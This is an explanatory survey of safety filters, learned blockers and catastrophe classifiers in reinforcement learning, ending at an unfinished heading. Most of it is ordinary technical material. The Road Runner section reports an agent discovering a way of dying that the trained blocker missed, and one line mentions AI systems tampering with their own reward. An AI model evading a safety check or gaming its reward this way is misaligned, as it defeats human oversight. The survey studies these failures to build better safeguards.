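# Predictive safety filters and learned catastrophe classifiers in reinforcement learning

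## What a safety filter does and how its errors are counted

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes before it reaches the machine, then allows, alters or replaces it to try to prevent a few outcomes the designers consider unacceptable, such as a collision, a fall or a spill. Engineers have put such filters on cars, drones and walking robots. If they can write down exactly how a machine moves, they can sometimes compute the filter and prove that it works. Otherwise, they train a neural network to predict which actions will end badly, and its predictions are sometimes wrong.

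The need is greatest in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. For example, a small robot might have to carry parcels across a room without hitting the wall. Its state is the information needed to predict what happens next, in this case its distance from the wall and its speed. Its action is what it controls at each step, in this case how hard it accelerates or brakes. After each step it receives a reward, a number that is higher when the parcels move faster. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward.

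With plain trial and error, the robot learns that the wall is bad only by driving into it. This is like buying a tiger to learn about tigers instead of buying a book about them, a choice posed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

A very large penalty can discourage an agent from hitting the wall, whereas a filter blocks the action. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested penalties in three Atari games, with certain events defined as catastrophic. In two of the games, the penalty exceeded the total reward an agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, which caused more than 10,000 in each game, but their catastrophe rate never settled at zero. In Pong, this was due to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that has stopped causing catastrophes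 gradually loses what it learned about them and then causes them again. A penalty therefore keeps working only if catastrophes keep happening.

### A forecaster, a fallback and a switch

Control engineers had developed filters under several names, with separate vocabularies, before Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, showed that they share one structure. Every filter has a forecaster (their term is "safety monitor"), which scores a proposed action in the current state. It has a fallback policy, the behaviour it switches to when it refuses an action. And it has a rule for intervening. In the simplest version, with Δ for the forecaster's score, the action that reaches the machine is

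φ(s, a) = a if Δ(s, a) ≥ 0, and π_fallback(s) otherwise.

For the parcel robot, the forecaster estimates whether the robot could still stop short of the wall after the proposed action. The fallback is full braking, and the intervention rule is to brake whenever the forecaster estimates that the robot could not stop in time. Some filters use a gentler rule and choose the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. This avoids the jerky motion that *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes when a policy keeps pushing toward the boundary and the filter repeatedly brakes hard. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), researchers have given the intervention rule much less attention than the fallback.

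Under Hsu and colleagues' definition, a forecaster only has to be right when it passes an action. A passing score must imply that the system has not already failed and that the fallback can prevent failure from then on, starting from the state the action leads to. A failing score need not imply anything, so the forecaster can be as cautious as its builder likes.

Their central theorem follows from this. If the fallback works from the starting state, it will work at every later step, whatever actions the task policy proposes, including actions chosen to cause a crash. This is because the filter accepts an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. Otherwise it applies the fallback, which leaves the system in another state from which the fallback works. The filter may never use the fallback, but must keep it available.

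The theorem holds whether the fallback is good or bad. However, *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that a filter with a weak fallback has to intervene often and confines the system to a smaller region. For example, a robot with worn brakes has to start braking further from a wall.

With a perfect filter, the agent could safely explore however it liked. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action a, the environment responds to the filtered action φ(s, a), and the agent therefore learns in an environment that is already safe. One team can then build the filter without knowing the task, while another trains the agent without considering safety. These benefits depend on the forecaster being right whenever it passes an action, and Hsu and colleagues state that a neural network forecaster can't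 guarantee this.

### States that are already lost

The failure set is the set of states that count as catastrophes. A filter that guards only these states does not work.

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) toward a barrier that blocks the whole road 40 metres ahead. The car is still on the road and undamaged, but with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2b) = 30²/16, or about 56 metres, to stop. Even under full braking, it will hit the barrier at roughly 58 km/h. A filter that checked only for a collision in the next tenth of a second would pass every action until the last few metres, then switch to a fallback that could no longer prevent the crash.

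The car is in the unsafe set, which contains every state from which the system can no longer avoid the failure set, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same braking formula for a robot approaching a wall. The robot is collision-free as long as its distance from the wall is positive, but it is safe only if that distance is at least its braking distance.

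A hazard is a proposed action that would take the system into the failure set or the unsafe set. For example, suppose the parcel robot is 0.65 metres from the wall and moving toward it at 1 metre per second. It can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, and it chooses an action every tenth of a second. If it holds its speed for one step, it ends up 0.55 metres from the wall and needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it can still avoid a collision. If it accelerates as hard as it can, it ends up 0.545 metres away and needs 0.605 metres to stop. Accelerating is therefore a hazard, even though the robot would hit the wall only about three quarters of a second later, after braking fully at every step in between.

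Strictly, the unsafe set depends on what the best possible controller could do, but the standard numerical method for computing it works only up to about six state variables, according to Hsu and colleagues. Builders mostly judge safety by what their own fallback can do instead. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steer a simulated ball through a maze. They call an action a hazard if the ball touches a wall or an obstacle during the action or during the braking that follows. Some of those hazards would count as safe actions if the fallback could swerve as well as brake. Any count of hazards therefore depends on the fallback, and the miss rates of two filters with different fallbacks are not comparable unless someone has relabelled the data.

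### Judging one step, looking ahead, or planning

A one-step classifier takes the state and the proposed action and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. The best-known kind is the blocker, which imitates a human overseer's decisions to stop actions. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a correction at the last moment can still prevent. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, which it can always avoid by moving up just before it gets there. A last-moment correction often can't prevent the loss of a point, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. A classifier can in principle catch that earlier mistake, but only if whoever labelled the data recognised it at the time.

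A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later, given how the agent will behave afterwards. It can rate the car's situation as dangerous with 40 metres of road left, because earlier runs through similar states ended at the barrier. A critic whose only signal is "failed" or "did not fail" learns from failures, and Hsu and colleagues note that this makes it slow to train and impractical on a real robot without a good simulator. Its estimate also depends on the policy that acts next, so the same speed near the same barrier is less dangerous if a careful policy takes over.

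The remaining option is a predictive safety filter, which accepts an action only if it can plan a safe continuation from the resulting state, such as one that ends with the robot at a standstill. It doesn't need crashes in its training data, but it does need a model of how the robot moves and enough computing time to run that model at every step. These methods combine well. In Derajić's method, for example, a planner computes a short plan and a learned safety function evaluates the state at the end of it.

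### Misses and false refusals

Any of these forecasters can make two kinds of error. A miss is a hazard that the filter accepts, and the miss rate is the share of hazards it accepts. A false refusal is a safe action that the filter refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of safe actions it refuses. Conservatism is the extent to which a filter refuses safe actions.

A miss is more serious than a false refusal, because a miss can end in a catastrophe while a false refusal only loses some progress on the task. But a filter can easily reach a miss rate of zero by refusing everything. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, but that customers may return it. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an earlier laboratory study in which a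 rule for stopping a robot near people had no misses but gave false alarms in 65% of frames. The paper explains that the rule took account of how far to the side a person stood but ignored how far ahead. It recommends always reporting both error rates with their denominators.

The denominators matter because hazards are usually rare. Suppose a filter with a 2% miss rate and a 5% false-refusal rate checks 100,000 actions proposed by an agent, 100 of which are hazards.

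| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 94,905 | 4,995 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 94,907 | 5,093 | 100,000 |

Of the filter's 5,093 refusals, 98 are warranted, or about 2%. A person reviewing them would see about fifty false alarms for each warranted refusal, and would soon want to loosen the threshold. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the filter either, because the filter gives the right verdict on 95% of actions, while accepting every action would be right 99.9% of the time.

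When hazards are common, a larger share of refusals is warranted. In the maze data of Mootz and colleagues, which came from random actions in a cramped space, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards. Their filters accepted about 2% of hazards and refused between 16% and 32% of safe actions, which makes them much more conservative than the filter in the table. Even so, at those rates between two fifths and just over half of the refusals would be warranted. This share depends on the agent and its surroundings at least as much as on the filter, so it is a poor figure for comparing filters from different settings.

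It also matters where the errors fall, so error rates over all possible states are a rough guide to what happens on the states an agent actually reaches. Wang and colleagues tested seven ways of approximating the safe states of a simulated race car, for which they could compute the exact safe set, and then ran each as a filter over 100 trials. They counted wrongly labelled states, whereas the table above counts actions. One neural network never labelled an unsafe state as safe but had a false-unsafe rate of 37%, by far the highest of the seven. The car using it had no collisions and covered more of the track than the car using the exact safe set, probably because most of the safe states that the network mislabelled were ones the car had no reason to visit. Another method had a false-safe rate of only 2.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 7.2%, but the car using it crashed in 27 of the 100 trials.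 Wang and colleagues suspect that the crashes came from the smoothing they had to apply to turn that method into a working filter.

A builder can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold on the forecaster's score. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a strict threshold that blocks many safe actions, then relaxing it until the agent can learn its task. Moving the threshold does not make the forecaster better at telling hazards from safe actions.

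### How misses add up

A 2% miss rate sounds respectable for a classifier. For a filter it is the chance of failure at each hazard, and an agent that runs for long enough meets many. If the filter misses each hazard independently with probability m, the chance of at least one miss in n hazards is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With m = 0.02, the chance of accepting at least one hazard is 18% after 10 hazards, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. Because an accepted hazard leads to an unrecoverable state, these are also the chances of at least one catastrophe. A robot that picks ten actions a second gets through the table's 100,000 actions, including the 100 hazards, in under three hours. Bringing the chance of a catastrophe over 50 hazards below 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.02%, a hundred times lower.

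The assumption that misses are independent is convenient but probably false, because misses tend to cluster around the things a forecaster handles badly. One filter that Mootz and colleagues built accepted 1.8% of hazards overall but 15% of those due to a movable block, because the block was missing from the compressed camera image the filter used. With this clustering, some deployments go better than the formula suggests, but a robot that works among movable blocks is almost certain to crash within 50 such hazards. A learning agent also changes which hazards it proposes as it learns, and may either stop proposing them or drift toward the ones the filter accepts.

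A builder first needs examples of hazards, and has to get them without causing the catastrophes that the filter is meant to prevent. Human overseers can supply labels by intervening, and a blocker can learn from those, but people intervene late and inconsistently, so the labels need correcting. The builder then chooses a forecaster, which can be a blocker, a critic with a recovery policy, a planner, or, for a robot that has to work from camera images, a learned model of the world. The forecaster needs a threshold, a way to detect when it is outside its training data, and some protection against kinds of catastrophe that nobody thought to label. An agent can then train and run behind the filter while somebody measures how often the filter misses. This is slow when hazards are rare, but nobody can say how far to trust the filter without it. Software agents run by language models need the same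 steps, but their failures are much harder to specify than a robot hitting a wall.

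## Collecting examples of catastrophe without causing any

A forecaster learns to recognise hazards from examples, and the simplest way to get examples is to let the machine fail. But suppose a robot faces two identical buttons, one that starts its charger and one that destroys it. The robot has no experience that would help it distinguish them, and it can't learn from pressing the wrong one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general result for environments with traps, which are situations an agent can never escape. It describes two environments such that any learning algorithm does badly in at least one, with losses that keep growing for as long as it runs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions.

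The agent therefore needs knowledge from another source. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone already has this knowledge for any task people can do, and that the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Developers can build it into a simulator, stage failures by hand, or ask people to judge hypothetical behaviour.

### Simulators that model damage

A robot can break things in a simulator for free, but most simulators don't register that anything broke. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added damage to two existing simulators of household robots. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it whenever a force, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what the object can take. For mechanical damage, the loss at each step is

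d = Λ · max(ε − E, 0), with ε = αF∥ + βF⊥.

Here ε is the load on the object, E is the load it can bear, and Λ is how quickly it deteriorates once the load exceeds E. F∥ is the sum of the contact forces along the object's direction of acceleration, as in a collision, and F⊥ is the sum of those at right angles to it, as in a squeeze. α and β weight the two sums separately, because an object such as a paper cup can survive a drop but not a tight grip. Damage from heat, cold and liquids follows the same pattern, although only one of the two simulators can model it.

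The health readings label every moment of a simulated run automatically, and they differ a lot from the usual record of whether the robot completed its task. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4%. Using completed tasks as examples of safe behaviour would therefore train the filter to treat damage as safe.

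Balaji and colleagues used the readings to choose training data for robot policies, rather than to train a filter. One policy learned from demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health readings. A second learned from a larger set that excluded every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Both ran on a real robot arm, which had to shelve a cereal box and pour water next to a laptop. Over 20 trials each, the first policy behaved unsafely 75% of the time and the second 15%, and they completed tasks at about the same rate. The test was small, but it suggests that even a rough model of damage can produce useful labels for real objects.

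The main drawback is that somebody has to set the limits for each object by hand. Suppose an egg cracks under a load of 30 newtons, but the user sets its limit at 40. The simulator records no damage from a 35-newton grip, and a classifier trained on its output learns to label this grip safe. More simulated data reinforces this mistake. Balaji and colleagues suggest using language models to fill in the limits, which would save work, but somebody would still have to check the limits against real objects.

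A simulator also produces only the failures that somebody thought to include. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) starts with a list of hazards, such as a blocked sensor or a cooling fault. The pipeline simulates the robot and its workspace in detail, introduces each fault, and generates thousands of labelled variants with different lighting, camera positions and human poses. Generating more variants doesn't produce examples of hazards missing from the list.

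### Staged failures, old recordings and near misses

When a failure is minor enough, a person can cause it on purpose. Li, Lei and colleagues (*Failure-Aware RL*, 2026) steered a robot arm by remote control into the kinds of failure they expected during learning, such as pushing an object into a wall or letting a ball roll out of bounds. They also recorded successful runs and recoveries from states close to failure. This took 30 to 60 minutes per task. They trained a forecaster and a fallback policy on the recordings, and the robot then had 73% fewer failures on average over 50 practice episodes.

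It took so little time partly because nothing valuable broke. The object was only "assumed to be fragile", and the team counted a collision with the wall as a breakage. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, similarly suggest that a robot that will carry porcelain could first practise by dropping plastic cups. This should teach the robot when a cup slips out of the gripper, but it would not teach it how hard it can put a porcelain cup down. Two well-known methods for training safety critics also start from tolerable failures. SQRL gets them from a practice environment, and Recovery RL gets them from a set of recorded violations.

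Staged failures depend on the builder guessing correctly how the robot will fail. Li and colleagues avoided this guesswork in simulation by adding random noise to the actions of a partly trained policy and keeping the runs that failed, so that the examples resembled the failures that practice would produce. They collected 20,000 to 200,000 sequences this way for each task, which nobody could do with real breakages. With the forecaster and fallback, the simulated robot still had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes over a million steps of practice, depending on the task, which was 44% fewer on average than without them.

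Recordings of past failures can be used without causing new ones, but there are usually few of them. *FailureGen* (2026) makes more by transferring the motion from a recorded failure into a recording of a successful run and generating a video of the result with a world model. In a preliminary comparison, a detector trained on real and generated videos missed 3 of 36 failure intervals (8%), while one trained only on real videos missed 8 (22%), a difference of only five intervals. The detector also marks failures as they appear on video, whereas a filter has to refuse an action before the failure occurs. The method puts known failures in new settings, so it can't supply a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

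*Guardian* (2025) derives its failure examples automatically from successful demonstrations, both simulated and real, so it needs no recorded failures. This takes little effort, but real footage of a successful run does not show anything breaking or spilling.

Near misses take even less effort to collect, because careful operation produces them anyway. They are useful when danger builds up gradually, as when a robot approaches the edge of a platform. Rahtz and colleagues describe a case where the danger is sudden, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and then it is lost, so there is no intermediate state for a person to label as dangerous.

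### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST, a method that generates examples of imagined behaviour, has a person judge them, and trains a model on the judgements before the agent acts. ReQueST learns a complete reward function, including what counts as doing the task well, whereas a filter needs only the part that recognises unsafe states.

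The method starts with a model of the environment, usually learned from recorded movements. For any trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, this model gives a probability p(τ), which is high if the trajectory is realistic. A person labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict these labels, and their average prediction gives the reward

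R̂ = P(good)·R_good + P(neutral)·R_neutral + P(unsafe)·R_unsafe.

In one experiment, the three constants were 1, 0 and −10. ReQueST then searches for the next trajectory to show the person:

τ_query = argmax over τ of [J(τ) + λ log p(τ)].

J measures how useful the person's answer is likely to be, and λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of J:

- The disagreement between the four networks, which finds borderline cases.
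- The predicted reward, which finds behaviour that the networks may wrongly rate as good.
- The negative of the predicted reward, which finds more examples of unsafe behaviour.
- The distance from trajectories that already have labels.

The person labels the new trajectories, the networks retrain, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a flat map with a trap in the upper right corner. During training the agent started in the lower left and rarely went near the trap, but in the test it started next to the trap. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned from labels on real movements recognised none of the unsafe states and failed 75% of the time.

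Much of what the agent learned about a catastrophe it had never encountered came from the experimenters. They wrote the rules of motion into the program instead of having the agent learn them. They set λ to zero, so an imagined step could end anywhere on the map, including inside the trap. The "person" was a program given the trap's location. The experiment shows that ReQueST can query the right places when a reliable judge is available.

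Their other test with unsafe states was a racing game seen through images, in which leaving the road was unsafe. ReQueST had to learn its model of the environment from random driving, which may include the failures it is meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues argue that the same model can serve many later tasks, so these failures need not be repeated for each one. Unrealistic trajectories had worked on the map but were hard to interpret in the game, where ReQueST did best when it showed only trajectories that its model predicted could happen. Searching for low-reward behaviour mattered most in this game, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data.

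### The same method with real people

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with paid contractors in a virtual 3D world. The agent saw the world through a first-person camera and had to collect up to three apples without falling off a platform. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the platform, with instructions to cover as much of it as possible and stay away from the edge. This produced 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each, from which a neural network learned to predict what the camera would show after each action.

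A contractor then spent eight hours judging 500 imagined clips generated from random actions. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale as soon as it came close to the edge. After training on these judgements, the method searched for 100 clips with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest, and the contractor spent another two hours judging them the same way. The human work totalled 170 hours, of which 160 went into the model of the environment.

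Even in the best case, a standard reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. More careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. The ReQueST agent made very few errors in the actual environment, but it ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

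Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the environment model and collected new judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This result is better evidence than the one from the flat map that an agent can learn to avoid something absent from its data. The method probably worked because the edge was visible in the safe recordings and the contractor knew that going over it meant a fall.

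In a second version of the task, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high. It hardly learned to collect apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. It had more unsafe events here than on the platform, especially in the smaller arenas, where the blocks were hard to avoid.

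Most of the remaining problems came from poor predictions. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours, so the predicted reward fluctuated. Planning was also slow: a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. The hardest problem in building a filter this way is knowing when the learned model is good enough. Its error on held-out judgements was a poor guide to how the agent behaved, so Rahtz and colleagues chose its settings by running agents in the actual environment. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in the real world, where those trial runs could cause catastrophes.

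Video prediction has improved since then, and *FailureGen* could adapt an existing video model instead of training its own. But builders still collect real failures. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, built a filter for a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. They used 900 remote-controlled runs, with failures marked frame by frame. Their method searches a world model for the worst plausible outcomes, much as ReQueST searches for low-reward behaviour, but it can't find outcomes the model hasn't learned to represent. A person can point out the edge of a platform in safe footage, but a world model probably needs examples of eggs flipping to predict how an egg flips.

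### When the prior knowledge is wrong

An agent can learn about catastrophes it has never experienced if a person, a simulator or a recording supplies the missing information. Any mistakes in that information carry over to the model that predicts catastrophes, and they usually can't be detected from its training data.

An environment model trained only on safe recordings may predict solid ground beyond the edge of a platform. A person watching the imagined clip would see an agent walking on solid ground and label it safe, even though the real agent would fall. Blurred predictions cause a similar problem. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a clip a score of zero when it was too distorted to make out, the same score as for an agent looking at a blank wall. This is reasonable when the task is collecting apples, but a filter trained on those scores would treat anything the model cannot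 render clearly as harmless. The filter's builder should discard such clips or label them unsafe, and will also need a way to detect unreliable predictions once the filter is running.

The person can also be wrong. ReQueST assumes people can recognise unsafe states, or at least a wider region around them. Reddy and colleagues doubt that people can do this for decisions with distant consequences, such as managing public transport or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues add that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their own reward that people can't recognise. Asking more questions doesn't help in these cases, because the answers contain the same mistake.

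Even with correct labels, the forecaster has to apply them to states that nobody labelled. This requires an assumption that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls local generalisation, meaning that knowledge transfers between similar states, but less reliably as they become less similar. The paper's agent asks a human mentor for help whenever a situation is unlike anything it has seen. Under this and some standard assumptions, the agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while needing less and less help.

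The two identical buttons violate the assumption, because an agent that has safely pressed one would treat the other as familiar and press it without asking. A builder who suspects that such lookalikes exist has to either label each one separately or have someone who can tell them apart watch the agent and block its mistakes for as long as it is learning.

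## Training a blocker on a human overseer's interventions

A person who watches an agent and stops its mistakes can prevent catastrophes from the first step. But an agent learning an Atari game can need 100 million steps, and nobody can watch that many. Saunders and colleagues proposed that the person watch only the beginning of training. A program records each decision to intervene, and a blocker learns to imitate those decisions and then replaces the person.

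### How the scheme works

In the first of three phases, an untrained agent plays the game at reduced speed while a person watches every frame and can replace any action before it reaches the game. The person needs no written definition of a catastrophe and blocks any action that would be unacceptable even from a beginner. Two of the researchers did this for about four hours per game. For each frame, the program stored the screen, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

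The game then pauses while a neural network trains on these records. The network takes a screen and a proposed action and outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions the person would more likely have blocked. The blocker rejects any action that scores above a threshold, which Saunders and colleagues set low to avoid letting through actions the person would have blocked. The person can stop overseeing the game once the blocker does well on records it did not train on.

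Finally, the blocker takes over from the human overseer and the game runs at normal speed, for 12 to 24 hours in these experiments. The blocker stays in place permanently, even after the agent has mastered the game.

When the blocker refuses an action, another has to replace it. A blocker could learn which one to choose from the human overseer's replacements, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong, the blocker moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and cancelled the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the blocker accepted its action. The blocker never refused the action with the lowest score, so that the agent always had a move left. It would therefore have allowed a hazardous action if every available action had been hazardous.

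The agent also receives a penalty, in place of its reward, each time the person or the blocker rejects an action. Otherwise it would collect the reward for the replacement action and have little reason to stop proposing dangerous ones, so its safety would depend on the blocker catching every one. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested a related scheme with and without a penalty on a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Without the penalty, the agent's results varied more and it never settled on the best policy. A larger penalty close to the forbidden area further reduced the number of catastrophes, but made the task harder to learn.

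### Results in three Atari games

In Pong, the paddle was not allowed near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. Neither agent caused a catastrophe, and both learned to play well. Agents with the blocker also earned more reward than agents that were only penalized for catastrophes. The Pong blocker worked equally well with agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. However, that zone is a fixed strip of the screen, so there are few ways to enter it that would look new to the blocker.

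Road Runner was harder. The player controls a bird fleeing a coyote, and losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Agents in this game tend to learn that they can score more by dying at the right moment, because they then replay part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The agent therefore had an incentive to find any way of dying that the blocker missed.

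With the first version of the blocker, deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still prevented the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker failed because this position looks so different from the rest of the game.

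The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. It is unclear from the experiment how much of the original failure came from wrong labels and how much from the unfamiliar position. The new blocker still had misses, and at 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames, compared with 80,000 without oversight.

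### Why penalised agents forget

The blocker has to stay in place because the agent never entirely stops proposing catastrophic actions, even in Pong. The cause might have been catastrophic forgetting, or it might have been chance, since the agent chose its actions at random according to learned probabilities and could occasionally pick a bad one. To tell these apart, Saunders and colleagues switched off the randomness, the learning, or both, and counted how many catastrophes the agent attempted per episode while the blocker stopped the attempts.

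| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choice of actions did not reduce its attempts at catastrophic actions while it was still learning. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters, and doing both eliminated them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

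The first version of *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) described the mechanism in 2016. An agent's network trains on the agent's own experience. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, they make up a vanishingly small share of that experience, so the network's estimates for catastrophic states can drift as it learns about other states.

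In the simplest example, a player on a hill gets more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes past the top. A standard agent quickly learned to turn back before falling. With further training, it gradually came to move uphill from every position and fell off.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. This network has its own store of dangerous states, which the program never empties, and half of every training batch comes from that store. Its prediction lowers the value that the agent learns to expect from a state:

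y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here y is the value the agent learns for its latest action, r is the reward it received, and Q is its estimate of the total future reward for the best action a′ in the next state s′. F is the predicted probability of a catastrophe, and λ sets how heavily F counts. Intrinsic fear penalizes dangerous actions without blocking them. It retains information about past catastrophes better than an ordinary penalty does, but the second network needs real catastrophes to learn from.

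On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Agents with intrinsic fear also scored higher than standard ones in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but lost them at about the same rate in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agents had learned to accept catastrophes in exchange for points.

They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. The guarantee is much weaker for tasks that require working close to danger, such as their example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave.

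The number of steps the second network looks ahead mattered a great deal. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents kept failing because the network warned of danger only five steps before the pole fell, too late to save it. Lipton and colleagues extended the warning to 20 steps.

It is less clear whether an agent can avoid forgetting just by training on its old catastrophes more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this and found no improvement. Xu and colleagues stored safe and unsafe experience separately, and credited this with a large drop in catastrophes. But their agent also had a blocker and the comparison agent did not, so the blocker may have caused the drop.

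### The cost of a person's time

A blocker needs enough examples of catastrophic actions, and the person has to sit through many safe ones to see them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the average time the person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic observations needed to train the blocker. In Pong, the person's total time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four hours.

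Labelling for Pong took little time because the untrained agent frequently proposed catastrophic actions. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, labelling enough data to teach a network to recognise one strip of the screen would have taken 0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120, which is about 110 days without a break, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

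The penalty can cause the same shortage of examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that seeing enough shots at all three would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

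Xu and colleagues hid the environment's own penalty for catastrophes while the person was labelling, so that the agent kept making mistakes, and they sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle. Labelling took about 0.1 seconds per label and three to five hours per task, which works out to between 108,000 and 180,000 labels. Hiding the penalty and starting the agent near obstacles are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine they would create more dangerous moments while the only protection was one person's attention.

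Some catastrophes are also slow to appear. Montezuma's Revenge has ledges in many rooms, and agents at the time needed perhaps 100 million frames to reach all of them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take at least a year. A faster learner would reach the rooms sooner, but it would also learn to avoid ledges sooner, leaving the blocker with fewer examples.

### Letting a model look ahead

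In the original scheme, the person has to recognise a hazardous action when the agent proposes it. Xu and colleagues' method, model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention (MBHI), removes most of this burden. The person labels only contact with an obstacle, and a learned model of the environment predicts what leads to contact.

Before each action, MBHI simulates several steps of the agent's current policy in four learned models. Four blockers score every simulated step, and MBHI averages their scores across the models. If the average at any step exceeds the threshold, a planner takes over. It searches for a sequence of actions that earns reward and stays away from recorded unsafe states, then executes only the first action before MBHI checks again. The blockers learn to recognise the failure set, and simulating ahead lets MBHI use them to approximate the unsafe set.

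A comparison of two simulated pucks shows the benefit. One could stop immediately, and the other needed about a dozen steps to stop from full speed. A version of the original scheme, with the same blocker and planner but no simulation, protected only the first puck. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either. MBHI also explored and set penalties differently from the original scheme, but neither difference explains why the original failed only with the puck that was slow to stop.

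In three harder tasks, with a robot arm and a four-legged walker, MBHI had fewer catastrophes than the original scheme but did not eliminate them. Simulating further ahead than necessary added little safety with the pucks. But simulating too few steps makes the check useless, so the builder has to know roughly how long the machine needs to avoid a catastrophe.

### Recent attempts to save the overseer's time

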